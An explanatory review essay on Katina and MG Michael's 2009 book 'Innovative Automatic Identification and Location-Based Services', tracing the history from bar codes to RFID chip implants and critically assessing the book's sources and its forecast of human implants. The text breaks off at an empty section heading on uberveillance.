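# From Bar Codes to Chip Implants: Katina Michael and MG Michael's 2009 book on automatic identification

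## What is the book, and how was it made?

*Innovative Automatic Identification and Location-Based Services*, subtitled *From Bar Codes to Chip Implants*, is a book by Katina Michael and MG Michael, a married couple at the University of Wollongong in Australia. Much of it is a history of the technologies machines use to recognise things and people. In the rest, the Michaels argue that these technologies are on their way into the human body and ask how that would affect privacy and freedom. IGI Global, an academic publisher in Hershey, Pennsylvania, released the 514-page book in March 2009.

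Automatic identification (auto-ID) means identifying a living or nonliving thing without direct human intervention. People still help to capture the data, as Michael, Michael and colleagues conceded in an earlier conference paper, *The hybridization of automatic identification techniques in mass market applications* (2006). For example, a cashier passes a tin of soup over a scanner, and the machine recognises it. Auto-ID may identify an individual or only a kind of thing. The bar code on the tin normally identifies only the product, whereas a bank card has to identify one customer. The book covers bar codes, magnetic-stripe cards, smart cards (which carry a chip), biometrics such as fingerprints, and radio-frequency identification (RFID), in which a reader picks up a code from a tag by radio.

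Michael and Michael define location-based services, the other half of the title, as the ability of an information system to give a user's position, either from a device the user carries or from the user's position in a given context. They treat these services together with automatic identification because one device can do both jobs, as a 1998 experiment shows. Kevin Warwick, a professor at the University of Reading, had a transponder (a radio tag that responds to a reader's signal) implanted in his body, and his department fitted readers along its corridors. Because each reader's location was known, the system identified and located Warwick whenever a reader picked up his code. It could then show him moving across a map of the building or switch on the lights as he entered his office.

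Michael and Michael think a further step, working out who somebody is from where they are, matters more. The preface gives no example, but a phone with no name attached that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one desk would leave little doubt about its owner. They expect this to change police work, emergency services and the way families hear that a relative is in trouble. None of it strictly needs an implant, since a phone in a pocket will do, so the case for putting a chip under the skin has to rest on other grounds.

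### From a student project to a joint book

In April 1996 Katina Michael was an information-technology student on a work placement at Andersen Consulting in Sydney. In the firm's library she found a report with a cartoon of a man with a blank computer screen for a head. Michael (2017) recalled in a magazine editorial, *Go "Get Chipped"*, that the picture had stayed with her. Her final-year project at the University of Technology, Sydney, asked whether governments might one day put identifiers inside the body. In December she joined Nortel Networks, a telecommunications equipment maker, as a graduate engineer.

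In the preface, the authors date the project to 1996 at Nortel, but by Katina Michael's later account, her doctorate began as a study of smart cards in government. She changed the subject after reading about Warwick's Cyborg 1.0 experiment on the back page of the company newspaper at Nortel, one of the experiment's sponsors. It was in a short column about how implants were destined to be our future. Her curiosity therefore dates from 1996, but the study that became the book began in 1998 or soon after. Her fellow engineers were unimpressed and compared the idea to *The Six Million Dollar Man*, a television series about a man rebuilt with bionic parts.

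Katina Michael's day job in network planning at Nortel seems to have shaped what she looked for in her research. In her *CV*, she counts about 100 business and network planning studies for the company across Asia and North America. By 2001, other researchers were examining the ethics of chips in the brain, but she was more interested in a sealed device in the arm or upper torso that could handle everyday banking and telephone calls.

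Katina Michael moved to Wollongong as a lecturer in 2002 and finished her doctorate a year later. Her 375-page thesis, *The technological trajectory of the automatic identification industry* (Michael, 2003), compared five technologies, with the firm as the central actor. She found that none of the five was replacing the others.

MG Michael is a theologian and historian whose research covers ethics, national security and the Apocalypse of John, the last book of the New Testament. Michael and Michael credit their collaboration with turning a purely technical work into one that also dealt with law, philosophy, culture and religion, in language the general public could follow. In a later paper, *Demystifying the number of the beast in the book of revelation*, MG Michael (2010) reviewed ancient methods of decoding the number 666 and asked whether it has any connection with microchip implants.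 He also asked about citizens who might not want to join a scheme such as national healthcare if its technology conflicted with their beliefs. That question would probably never come up in a study centred on firms, but it matters for adoption as well as ethics, because a chip that part of the population refuses on principle cannot serve as everybody's identifier.

The division of labour was less tidy than the preface suggests. Katina Michael's thesis abstract already used the word "electrophorus", the couple's term for a person who carries an embedded electric technology, and called for safeguards against the misuse of tracking implants. In 2006 MG Michael coined "uberveillance" for constant electronic surveillance that, in its ultimate form, works from inside the body. The term placed a concern from her thesis in a broader context.

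The book's material on location also grew after the thesis. From 2004 to 2009 Katina Michael directed a research group on location-based services with Andrew Corporation, which also helped fund the work. The university's record of the book lists the number of an Australian Research Council grant. The only Discovery grant from the council in her CV, dated 2008, was $192,000 to study how Australia should regulate the location industry.

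### Systems of innovation

In the second chapter, *Innovation Studies*, Michael and Michael review earlier research to find a framework. They sort the studies by topic and then by date, record the theory and method behind each, and give more space to recent work than to research done without knowledge of information technology. They choose systems of innovation, an approach from evolutionary economics.

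Economists traditionally began with a production function, a formula that relates inputs such as labour and capital to output. A new technology appears in the formula as more output from the same inputs. That may be enough to measure growth, but it does little to explain why one device spread and a rival did not. The systems approach looks at everyone who had to act before the device could spread: manufacturers, customers, standards bodies, regulators and universities.

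A smaller study, *Is it the End of Barcodes in Supply Chain Management?* (McCathie and Michael, 2005), shows how this works. It uses the economist Charles Edquist's framework to examine the technical, institutional, organisational and economic sides of the bar code. The first bar code patent dates from 1949, but industrial and supply-chain uses were not fully running until the 1970s. The invention alone was not enough. Industry bodies had to agree on shared codes, so that a label meant the same thing to every company that handled the goods, and big retailers such as Wal-Mart had to persuade their suppliers to print the codes.

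A *technological trajectory*, the term in the thesis title, is the course a technology follows as each round of development builds on the last. The authors' most important example is the radio tag, which people wore before a few of them had it put under the skin.

The *selection environment* is the set of conditions under which buyers choose between techniques. Michael and colleagues describe a bank that chose magnetic-stripe cards in the mid-1980s so that customers could withdraw cash from machines. Fraud then rose because the stripe offers little security and criminals had become better at exploiting it. The bank had to move towards smart cards while considering the cost of replacing every card in circulation.

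*Path dependency* means that early choices narrow later ones. A chip is far smaller than a bank card, but magnetic-stripe cards were already so common that smart cards had to keep the same standard dimensions.

Sydow (2009) argued that path dependence, a term scholars use loosely, has to mean more than the past influencing the present, and tied it to persistence and lock-in. The best-known example is the keyboard standard that the economist Paul David studied. The bank card meets this stricter definition because slots and readers all over the world are built for its size. The path from bar code to implant does not obviously meet it, since putting bar codes on products does not oblige anyone to accept a chip in the arm. A trajectory in the book's sense describes where a technology has gone so far, and it takes a further argument to show that the technology must continue in that direction.

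### Cases, documents and interviews

Michael (2003), in *Trends in the Selection of Automatic Identification Technology in Electronic Commerce Applications*, described her design as multiple embedded case studies. Each of the five technologies is a case within a larger case, the auto-ID industry. The book illustrates each technology with particular uses, with shops and education for the bar code, and medicine and telecommunications for the smart card. She studied the five together because earlier researchers had not treated auto-ID as a field. In support of this, Michael and colleagues later reported that only about a dozen of the hundreds of articles they reviewed had "automatic identification" in the title.

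All five technologies in the book found a market, although the smart card took much longer than its promoters had promised. With no outright failure for comparison, it is hard to tell which conditions led to success. The finding that the techniques coexist is also less surprising because the book covers only techniques that survived.

Most of the evidence comes from documents. For the 2006 paper, the team read industry trade sources, looked for recurring patterns and presented them as a narrative. The book uses much the same method. For the forecasting chapter, Michael and Michael also drew on university research, the United States patent database and commercial ventures around the world. Patents give a reasonable idea of what inventors hope to sell, but they are poor evidence of what people will buy.

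Michael and Michael also rely on newspapers, websites, press releases and even science fiction. They defend this by arguing that refereed journals and scholarly volumes take too long to appear, so a researcher who waits for them will miss the newest work. They point to academic experts in mobile commerce who still did not know that companies were implanting chips in people. They add that an author must substantiate every claim from non-academic sources and tone down the exaggerations.

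This is a fair defence for a fast-moving subject, but the sources have more basic problems than exaggeration. Companies announce launches but seldom announce that a product has been dropped, so a collection of press cuttings will tend to overstate how quickly new technology is being adopted. Trade sources also have something to sell. The 2006 paper cites the chief executive of a magnetic-stripe equipment maker, who said that predictions of the stripe's end were at least fifty years early. It also cites full-page advertisements from 1997 in which the Australian bank ANZ promoted its coming smart cards. The advertisements show what ANZ wanted its customers to expect. To its credit, the paper also quotes a 1997 trade estimate that banks had issued fewer than 5 per cent of the world's smart cards.

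Katina Michael's textbook case study *The Automatic Identification Trajectory* (2003) opens with press coverage that misjudged ENIAC, an early American computer. Headline writers in 1946 called it a Frankenstein and a wizard.

Seven interviews supplement the documents, each printed after the chapter it belongs to. The interviewees are Judy Nachum, a Holocaust survivor whom the Nazis forced to wear the yellow star; Alan Brimicombe, a specialist in geographic information; Christofer Toumazou, who builds biomedical devices; Ian Angell of the London School of Economics; Warwick; Amal Graafstra, who had himself chipped as a do-it-yourself project; and Kenneth Lea, who talks about people with dementia who wander. The interviews add experience that no trade magazine would carry. They are less useful as a check on the history because, by the book's descriptions, none of the seven spoke for a bank,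 a retailer or a standards body, the parties on whom the systems-of-innovation account depends. McCathie and Michael had provided a better check with only two interviews, one with an employee of a bar code supplier and one with a user at an oil refinery.

### Seventeen chapters and two purposes

The book has three parts. Chapters 1 to 4 give the background: definitions, the innovation literature, identification since antiquity, and national security after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Chapters 5 to 9 cover the five technologies one by one, chapter 10 describes the patterns among them, and chapter 11 covers geographic information systems, which link stored records to places on a map. This second part is closest to the thesis. Chapters 12 to 17 discuss where the technologies are heading and what they may do to people, and include the conclusion and a philosophical epilogue.

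Michael and Michael did most of the research between 1998 and 2003 and added major later events before publication, so most of the evidence was at least six years old when the book came out in 2009. They chose 1998 because of Warwick's implant, which they call the first official one in a person, and 2003 because of the Jacobs family, the first family to receive the commercial VeriChip. In 2017 Katina Michael instead credited Eduardo Kac as the first, an artist who injected a chip above his own ankle in 1997 as a performance.

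That matters more for the book's use as a predictive work than as a historical source, the two purposes the authors give it in the preface. Press cuttings and company claims from around 2000 are good material for a historian because they record what people in the industry believed at the time, but a forecaster needs to know which of those beliefs were sound. In the twelfth chapter, *The Auto-ID Trajectory*, Michael and Michael (2009) use research conducted mainly up to 2003 to judge which technologies may be in wide use by 2020, and conclude that implants will become commonplace before too long. Elsewhere in the preface they describe the whole book as one big "what if" scenario meant to get the public thinking, which it could do even if its forecast for 2020 turned out to be wrong.

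## How does the book tell the history from bar codes to implants?

Michael and Michael begin their history in antiquity, with marks and records that people made and checked by hand. The simplest way to identify somebody is to remember their face, which works in a village, but memory was no longer enough as towns grew and railways carried people and goods further.

Fingerprints gained new uses over time. In the 1600s a fingerprint could stand in for a signature on a title deed. By the 1800s officials in India were taking fingerprints to stop pension fraud, and in 1892 police in Argentina became the first to solve a crime with them. Michael and Michael (2006), in *The proliferation of identification techniques for citizens throughout the ages*, followed identification from tattoos to smart cards and found that techniques introduced for one purpose gradually acquired others, and that in some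 cases people misused them. The use of citizen numbers spread from the census and welfare benefits to opening a bank account or getting a mobile phone. Michael and Michael think governments are moving towards a single number that a person keeps for life.

The book's worst example of how identification can be misused comes from the interview with Judy Nachum, the Holocaust survivor. The Nazis first used simple marks such as the yellow star to pick out Jewish people, then gathered them into camps, where identification became part of a calculated process of dehumanisation. A star exposed its wearer to any passer-by, and a number also let clerks link records, which the Nazis kept meticulously on paper. Michael and Michael conclude that there are clear limits to how governments should use computers to record their citizens. They think another holocaust on that scale is unlikely, but they expect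 that a digital system in the wrong hands would identify a targeted minority more precisely.

Historians agree that the Nazis did not depend on modern technology to find their victims. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims*, punch-card machines did process census returns and could show how many Jews lived in a German city. Jews in hiding also feared informers who would denounce them for a reward.

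The SS at Auschwitz used numbers to administer the prisoners it registered. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Tattoos and Numbers*, the SS first tattooed Soviet prisoners of war, who began arriving in October 1941, and from spring 1942 systematically tattooed incoming Jewish prisoners when it registered them. It gave no numbers to people it sent straight to the gas chambers, so the killing did not require numbers. Nachum's testimony is strong evidence of what a hostile state can do with a register. The claim that computers would make this worse is plausible, but it is the authors' own extrapolation.

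### Bar codes

A bar code is a row of dark bars and light spaces whose widths stand for 1s and 0s. A scanner measures the reflected light and turns the pattern into a number, which the shop's computer uses to look up the product and its price.

Wallace Flint studied how to automate supermarket checkouts in 1932. Two years later a group of inventors led by Kermode filed a patent on a forerunner of the bar code, which used four parallel lines to tell objects apart. Railway research managers met in Boston in 1959 to discuss their freight problems, and by 1967 railways were using a system of coloured bars.

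Supermarkets began work on a standard of their own in 1968. RCA, an electronics company, tried a bull's-eye symbol in a Kroger store in Cincinnati in 1972, but the industry settled on the straight bars of the Universal Product Code. In June 1974 a packet of Wrigley's chewing gum at Marsh's supermarket in Ohio became the first product scanned with the new code. Within two years the vast majority of retail items in the United States carried it. Labels cost manufacturers almost nothing to print, though, so that figure doesn't show how many shops had bought scanners.

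Michael and Michael attribute the bar code's success to its low price, well-established standards and worldwide acceptance. But a bar code holds little data, can't be changed after printing, and has to be in the scanner's line of sight.

### Magnetic-stripe cards

The stripe on a bank card contains magnetic particles. As SecureIDNews' *Chapter 1. Magnetic stripe basics* explains, an encoder reverses their direction at chosen points, and a reader detects the reversals and recovers the data. The data are the same at every swipe, so a thief can copy them to make a working card.

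IBM developed the magnetic-stripe card, and Mastercard says the inventor's wife suggested melting the strip onto a badge with her flat iron. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Long Life and Imminent Death of the Mag-Stripe Card*, the hard part for banks and airlines was getting customers to identify themselves quickly and securely to machines that handed out money or boarding passes, not building the machines. Some other card issuers used printed bar codes, but Michael and Michael explain in *Magnetic-Stripe Cards* that financial institutions rejected them as far less secure, presumably because anyone can see and copy a printed code.

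Magnetic-stripe cards were slow to catch on at first because they cost about $2 each. IBM needed several years to build a machine that could apply the stripes reliably at high speed. As volumes grew, the cost fell below five cents a card, according to IBM's *The magnetic stripe*. In 1970, 16 per cent of American families held a bank card, compared with more than two-thirds in 1998.

Michael and Michael treat the magnetic stripe and the bar code as a pair because both appeared in the late 1960s and took at least a decade to spread. The bar code identified the goods, and the stripe identified the means of payment. Shoppers can ignore the bar code on a tin, but cardholders have to carry the card, use it properly and take responsibility if something goes wrong. The card is the first technology in the book's history that required ordinary people to look after a machine-readable identifier of their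 own.

### Smart cards

A smart card carries a chip that can store data and, in more advanced cards, do calculations. The chip helps protect against copying. According to Mastercard, a modern bank card's chip creates a new code for every payment, which the issuing bank checks, so a thief gains little from an old code.

Michael and Michael, in *Smart Cards*, start with the German inventors Jürgen Dethloff and Helmut Grötrupp, who applied in 1968 for a patent on putting an integrated circuit into an identity card. Kunitaka Arimura filed a similar application in Japan in 1970. The turning point came in 1974, when Roland Moreno simulated a payment with a chip card in France and filed the first of a series of patents. One of them put stored money on a ring that connected to an electronic device, so the idea of wearing one's means of payment is about as old as the supermarket bar code. (Mastercard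 places the first chip card in France in the 1960s, which is hard to square with these dates.)

France stayed ahead in chip cards because its institutions acted together. Ten banks, with the support of the Posts Ministry, formed the Memory Card Group to launch a new payment system. More banks joined in 1981, afraid of being left behind, as trials ran in Blois, Caen and Lyon. France Telecom soon had payphones that took cards. American card companies were slower. In 1986 Visa published trial results showing that chip cards could improve security and lower costs, but a year later MasterCard decided to spend more time on market research.

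The forecasts for smart cards were far too optimistic. One put smart-card transactions at more than twenty billion a year by 2000, and Michael and Michael admit that the predictions of the mid-1980s did not come true. They ask whether expensive manufacturing was to blame or whether cardholders were not ready, but their own evidence suggests that neither was the main obstacle. The chip became widespread as the SIM card in mobile phones, and phone users did not object much. A phone company supplies the card to fit equipment made for it, whereas a bank card has to work in terminals that belong to thousands of shops and other banks. Mastercard also names terminals that could not read every chip card as a major problem.

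### Biometrics

A biometric system stores a reading of a body part or a habit, such as a fingerprint or a way of signing, and later compares new readings with it. Two readings of the same finger are never quite identical, so the designers have to decide how similar they must be to count as a match.

Cisco's *Lures of Biometrics* describes the two kinds of error this causes. The system can accept a stranger, which is a false match, or reject the right person, which is a false non-match. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but locks out more legitimate users, and a looser one does the opposite. Bar codes don't have this problem because the system only checks whether two numbers are the same.

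Police forces had used fingerprints for decades before they began matching them automatically in the 1970s. Biometric equipment was clumsy and expensive in the 1980s. Michael and Michael report that by the time of the book it was easy to install, and that large schemes normally combined more than one bodily characteristic. Governments used biometrics on citizens, and fun parks used them on visitors. The authors also ask who owns a biometric, and find that laws on this contradict one another.

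The Michaels call biometrics the first of the techniques to do away with cards and numbers altogether. This is true in that people no longer have to carry them, but a record is still stored somewhere, and whoever keeps it has much the same power as the keeper of a numbered file.

### RFID, from aircraft to pets

An RFID reader sends out a radio field. A passive tag has no battery, so it draws its power from this field, which induces a current in the tag's antenna. The current powers a chip that sends back the tag's code. The field weakens quickly with distance, so a passive tag can be located only when it is near a reader. This is why Kevin Warwick's department had to fit readers along its corridors.

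The book credits the American armed forces of the 1940s with one of the first uses of transponders, telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. *Radio Frequency Identification (RFID) Technology* credits the British instead. For the next four decades, transponders were used mostly in aerospace and a few other niches. In the late 1980s, the Dutch government asked for a system to track livestock, and manufacturers saw a much larger market.

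Ports had a use for it too. One writer in the 1990s described dock workers recording container numbers eighty thousand times a day with a dull pencil on soggy paper, for someone else to type in later. Farmers used tags to manage breeding and raise milk production, and conservationists used them to track endangered species. Some local councils made owners chip their cats and dogs, to reduce strays and show who owned them. The usual animal tag was a glass cylinder about the size of a grain of rice, placed under the skin.

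By then, engineers had solved most of the practical problems of putting an identifier into a living body. People still had to be persuaded to have one, because the authorities who could require chips for dogs could not require them for people. Several American states passed laws against compulsory chipping.

### The first people with chips

Warwick's 1998 chip, the first human implant in Michael and Michael's account, is easy to confuse with his later implant, but only the chip is automatic identification in the book's sense. The Engineer's *Cyborg pioneer Professor Kevin Warwick* lists an RFID chip in his arm in 1998 and, in 2002, electrode arrays in his own nervous system and his wife's. While the chip only sent its code to a reader, the arrays connected nerves to a computer, letting Warwick receive ultrasonic signals as an extra sense and exchange simple electronic messages with another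 person's nervous system.

The preface dates the Jacobs family's emergency-use VeriChips to 2003, and the chapter on the auto-ID trajectory gives the same year for the first commercial implant. However, *The social implications of humancentric chip implants* (Ip, Michael and Michael, 2008) says the technology reached the market in 2002. The first family to buy the product very probably did so when it came out, so the book's date looks a year late, even though Michael and Michael had already published the earlier one.

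Ip and colleagues also report that more people had become willing to have a chip since 2002, but that very few had done so. Adoption was still very low six years after VeriChip went on sale, whereas the new bar code was on most American groceries two years after the chewing gum was scanned.

Amal Graafstra, an American technology entrepreneur, belongs to a different group, the hobbyists. He had two RFID tags implanted and wrote the book *RFID Toys*. Michael and Michael interviewed him about convenience because he enjoys finding everyday uses for such devices. Other enthusiasts gathered on an internet forum called The Tagged. Katina Michael later wrote in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2017) that strangers flooded the forum with posts accusing its members of heralding the "mark of the beast", and that the group went underground to tinker in peace.

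All of these people were volunteers with unusual reasons to take part: a scientist, a family willing to be first, and a man who likes gadgets. Their cases show that an implant can work, but are a poor guide to what a bank's customers would accept.

### Migration, integration and convergence

In *The Auto-ID Technology System*, which follows the five histories, Michael and Michael (2009) identify three patterns that the histories share. *Migration* is a move from one technique to another, as when a bank switches from magnetic-stripe cards to chip cards. *Integration* puts several techniques on one device, which can be as simple as a plastic card with a bar code on one side and a magnetic stripe on the other. *Convergence* merges techniques so that they work as one. Michael and Michael's example is a smart card that communicates by radio.

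The bank card went through all of this, as Michael and colleagues detail in their 2006 paper. A bank that wanted to move to chips needed more than new cards. Cash machines, shop terminals, cash registers and self-service petrol pumps all read stripes, and somebody had to pay to replace or upgrade them. Shopkeepers had little reason to buy new terminals while few customers carried chip cards, and those cards were no use in shops that could not read them.

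The solution was a card with both a magnetic stripe and a chip. New customers received it straight away, and existing customers received it when their old card expired. It worked in old terminals through the stripe and in new ones through the chip, so banks and shops could each switch at their own pace. Some manufacturers also made smart cards that imitated a stripe card, which delayed the need to replace expensive readers. In Portugal, the SIBS payment company issued a card with a chip for small purchases and a stripe for credit. About a third of its nearly 7,000 chip terminals could read both.

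The hybrid card combined technologies as a by-product of the migration from one to another. Michael and colleagues warn that the longer the changeover takes, the more the hybrid card becomes the standard by default.

By 1997 France had completed the move from stripe to chip. Every French bank card had a chip, and shops used it instead of the stripe to process payments. France then had to replace its 1980s cards with new ones that met EMV, the international standard for chip payments. In most other countries the move to chips was barely noticeable until 2000. Plastic payment cards had taken almost forty years to spread widely, and the paper estimated that consumers worldwide would need another ten to become comfortable with a smart card that did several jobs.

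Convergence came last and is the rarest of the three. Michael and colleagues say that people often use the term for mere integration, or for one smart card that runs several applications. A contactless card is an example of true convergence, because the same chip can communicate through metal contacts or by radio.

The categories are not always distinct. Michael and colleagues first list a fingerprint record stored in a two-dimensional bar code as integration, and a few pages later they use much the same example for convergence. The overlap matters because Michael had already argued in 2003 that the patterns would help companies spot opportunities to combine techniques, and a company would want to know which pattern it was seeing.

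Michael and Michael estimate that a major new technique arrives about every ten years, and suggest that nanotechnology will probably bring the next, but their own dates hardly fit this pattern. The bar code and the magnetic stripe both reached the market in the late 1960s, when inventors were already filing the first smart-card patents. Police automated fingerprint matching in the 1970s. RFID is the oldest of the group if one counts the wartime transponders, or the youngest if one counts only commercial use.

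### Why the old techniques survive

The book's main finding, which comes from Michael's thesis, is that no technique replaced the others. A new technique usually solves a new problem and leaves the older techniques' markets largely intact.

Bar codes and RFID are the best test, since RFID was supposed to replace bar codes. According to a trade magazine that Michael and colleagues cite, an RFID tag stores more data than a bar code, works through dirt and paint, needs no clear line of sight and identifies goods as they move past. Some in the industry were sure that bar codes would become obsolete. Others, including a manager at the tag maker Sensormatic, expected RFID to be used on expensive goods and bar codes to remain on cheap ones, which Michael and colleagues thought more realistic. A tag that costs more than a printed label may be worth it on a leather coat but not on a tin of soup. Equipment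 manufacturers hedged by making printers that produced a bar code and an RFID tag on the same label.

The magnetic stripe has been just as hard to replace. In 2011, two years after the book came out, IEEE Spectrum reported that there were six billion bank cards in the world, and that these cards, tickets and other striped media went through readers about 50 billion times that year.

Although the techniques coexisted across the industry as a whole, one could still lose its best-known use to another. In French shops in 1997, the chip had replaced the magnetic stripe for purchases, even if cards still had a stripe on the back. Michael and colleagues expected the stripe to keep a niche in uses such as electronic tickets, though perhaps not in banking.

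In the Michaels' history, new identification techniques add to the older ones instead of replacing them. The book's subtitle, "From Bar Codes to Chip Implants", is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests a succession. On the Michaels' account, an implant could find a market without replacing cards. But nobody would need one merely because it was newer, so its promoters would have to find a job that a card or a phone does badly.

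## Why does the book expect identification to move into the body, and what does it fear?

Michael and Michael expect identification to move into the body because, in their view, people have already taken most of the steps that lead there. Shops label tins, farmers chip cattle, and patients walk around with pacemakers. The forecast runs through several chapters. Put together, its parts make this argument:

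1. Identification devices keep getting smaller, and more of them work by radio.
2. Their uses pass from objects to animals, and then to people.
3. Wearable computers and medical implants get people used to electronics on and in the body.
4. A major new identification technique arrives about every ten years.
5. So implants will before long become commonplace for control, convenience and care.

Even if the premises are all true, the conclusion doesn't follow. They make implants possible and perhaps familiar, but few people may want a device even if it is small and familiar.

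The point about size is correct but limited. Michael and Michael (2005), in *Microchipping people*, list the cards an ordinary citizen carries, from bank and health-insurance cards to those for the library and the gym. One chip under the skin could in principle replace them all. Masters and Michael (2007), in *Lend me your arms*, a survey of uses for implants, thought multiple implants more likely. Most readers worked only with chips from the same maker, so someone who signed up for several services might need several implants, and perhaps another procedure for each upgrade.

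The argument from animals to people is weaker, because cattle don't choose their tags and the tags did not always work well in cattle. Masters and Michael report that in a high percentage of cases the transponder moved within the animal's fat, raising the worry that somebody might eat it, and that there were moves to ban implants in herd animals.

Some of the evidence about people is also weaker than it looks. Masters and Michael write that an 11-year-old girl, Danielle Duval, had received a rechargeable tracking chip, but the headline of the newspaper article they cite, "Girl to get tracker implant to ease parents' fears", describes only a plan. *Microchipping people* says Britain had "openly announced" that it was considering chips for illegal immigrants, but Masters and Michael say only that someone had suggested it.

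The Michaels trace wearables back to a device that Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1961 to predict roulette. They stretch the term to include mobile phones and smart cards, which makes the move to implants look easier because nearly everybody then already uses a wearable. But someone with a phone also has a good reason not to go on to an implant. Pacemakers are also a poor guide to whether people will accept other implants, because staying alive is a much stronger reason to have surgery than paying for lunch. In 1994 a Motorola director, Bertrand Cambou, predicted that by 2004 everyone would have a chip inside them to monitor blood pressure, heart rate and cholesterol. Masters and Michael concede that this did not happen on time, though they still thought such uses feasible.

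The ten-year interval is the weakest support for the prediction. The book's own dates don't fit it, as the history of the five techniques showed, and even a perfectly regular interval would show only that something new was due, not that it would go under the skin. A chip implant also isn't a new technique in the book's sense, because it is RFID placed inside the body.

### Does coexistence help the case?

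Because old and new technologies can coexist, implants can spread without replacing the bank card, but there is also less reason to expect them to be more than a niche product. If magnetic stripes can survive for decades beside a better technology, most people may keep using whatever is good enough.

The Michaels' own account of how techniques change raises a more serious difficulty for their expectation that identification will move into the body. Banks could phase in the hybrid card as old cards expired, but people don't replace their bodies on a schedule, and the hybrid card has no obvious equivalent under the skin.

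For payment, an implant adds little to what a phone can do. In 2001 Nokia tested phone covers with RFID inside, which let drivers pay at McDonald's restaurants in New York by holding the phone near a reader. Masters and Michael comment that an implant would bring similar benefits. That is true, but the phone already had those benefits, and the implant adds only that nobody can leave it at home.

### Control, convenience and care

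The three uses in the forecast come from Katina Michael's work with Amelia Masters. They define an implant as serving convenience if it makes tasks easier, and care if it relates to medicine, health or wellbeing. It serves control if it gives the bearer power over some aspect of their life, or if it gives somebody else power over the bearer. These two kinds of control are nearly opposite, and much of the book's concern is that the first will turn into the second.

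The Michaels use their interview with Kevin Warwick to explore control. Warwick recalls in *Cyborg 1.0* that a voice box at the main entrance said "Hello" and his laboratory door opened as he approached. He had the chip put in his upper left arm because he was not sure how well it would work, and he could wave his arm about until the signal improved. He had it taken out after nine days because a hard knock could have shattered its glass and damaged his nerves.

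Warwick foresaw chips for money transfers, medical records, passports and driving licences, but acknowledged that using them to monitor people raises a considerable range of issues. Masters and Michael classify his experiment under convenience, though it also fits under monitoring. A door that opens automatically for an employee is convenient, but the employer can also use the log of when it opened to track that employee.

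Amal Graafstra, the hobbyist, favors implants for their convenience. Make's *Interview with RFID implanter* (2008) describes how he waved his hand to open his car and his home and to log in to Windows. He had a chip in each hand, one inserted by a cosmetic surgeon through a small cut and the other injected by his family doctor with a kit like those used for pets. In Adafruit's *5 questions for biohacker amal graafstra of dangerous things* (2016), he called the implants a simple, logical answer to a "boring, pedestrian problem".

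This argument is appealing, partly because it is modest. But Graafstra set up his own system and decided what it did, whereas a VeriChip customer paid $200 plus $10 a month and relied on a company's database. In *Amal Graafstra The Do-It-Yourselfer RFID Implantee*, Ip, Michael and Michael (2008) were surprised to find that hobbyists usually criticise commercial subscription implants and care a great deal about consent and the freedom to opt out. So although Graafstra is the best-known advocate of implants for convenience, his example is doubtful evidence for a mass market.

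One volunteer, Andreas Sjöström, used a chip implanted in his hand as his boarding pass for a flight from Stockholm to Paris in January 2016. According to Technology and Society's *Interview with Andreas Sjöström*, the trial worked but strengthened his view that such chips are less efficient than the alternatives.

The case for implants is strongest in Kenneth Lea's interview, which is about care. (The preface describes Lea both as someone with Alzheimer's disease and as a carer, so it is unclear which experience he mainly spoke from.) Lea considers how location technology might help find people with dementia who wander, and thinks existing systems are inadequate for those who need care around the clock. Cards and other removable devices are poorly suited to this because a person with dementia may forget a phone or pull off a bracelet.

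A passive chip is also bad at finding a lost person, since somebody lost in a wood is not close to a reader. Finding them would take a satellite positioning receiver and a power supply, and Masters and Michael list shrinking the receiver and safely recharging a tag inside the body among the unsolved obstacles. A hospital with the right reader could still use a passive chip to identify a confused stranger. Masters and Michael also ask whether a guardian has the right to impose an implant on someone with Alzheimer's disease. Lea's example makes that question hard to avoid, because the people with most to gain may be the least able to consent.

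Masters and Michael conclude that control is the dominant use and is also part of the other two, convenience and care. They reach this conclusion partly by counting a medical sensor as control over one's wellbeing, a definition so broad that almost any device would qualify. Their account of who drives each use is more helpful. They expect governments and companies to drive control through mandatory schemes, and service providers and consumers to drive convenience and care through voluntary ones.

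### Who decides?

The Michaels conclude from the history of auto-ID that technology is "autonomous by nature". Their evidence is that the uses of auto-ID kept changing, from nonliving things to living ones, from government to commerce, and from badges to implants. Yet they urge people in the preface to "remain the masters" of what they create, which would be useless advice if technology really followed its own course.

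A weaker reading makes the two compatible. People find uses for a technology that its inventors did not plan. Whoever designed tags for livestock did not decide that people should have them, but once the tags existed, somebody was likely to try them on people. Still, somebody was behind each change. The Dutch government wanted to track livestock, and a company saw a market in emergency patients. Some American states closed off another use by outlawing compulsory chipping. The interviewee Ian Angell also attributes the push for mass-market citizen identification to economics, which is a human motive.

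This reading suits the systems-of-innovation approach much better than autonomy does. It also weakens the forecast to a prediction of what will happen unless buyers, voters and legislators prevent it.

### The electrophorus

The trajectory ends with the electrophorus, the Michaels' word for the bearer of an embedded electric technology. They contrast it with the cyborg, which is part human and part machine. The new word seems meant to show that the bearer remains distinct from the device. By that definition, anyone with a pacemaker is an electrophorus, and Warwick was one for nine days in 1998.

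The contrast with the cyborg does not hold for long, because the Michaels ask the same questions about the electrophorus that people ask about cyborgs. They ask whether it still belongs to *Homo sapiens*, and at what point a person who adopts implants for enhancement becomes something other than human.

Michael and Michael (2009), in *The Rise of the Electrophorus*, look well beyond identification. They start from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who predicted in *The Technological Society* that machines would send knowledge from "electronic banks" straight to the human nervous system, bypassing consciousness. They report that forty years later visionaries still thought this possible by the turn of the twenty-second century, some eighty years after the book's forecast date for implants. A chip that returns a number to a door reader provides very little evidence about whether a machine could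 one day put knowledge into a brain.

The Michaels accept implants that heal illness or replace a lost function, such as those that help someone to see, hear, speak or move. But they warn against rushing into implants for enhancement, such as those chosen as a fashion statement or in the hope of immortality.

Most people would probably agree with the Michaels about the clear cases, but a single device can serve both therapy and enhancement. Warwick's nerve implant gave him an extra sense and also tested technology for disabled people. Gasson, in *Human ICT Implants*, noted that some medical devices were coming closer to making a restored function better than its natural level.

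A bigger problem for this book is that the distinction between healing and enhancement is of little use for judging identification chips. A chip with a patient's record number doesn't heal anything, and a chip that opens a front door hardly enhances the body. The important questions about both are who can read the chip and whether the bearer can refuse, and the distinction doesn't settle either question.

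### Uberveillance

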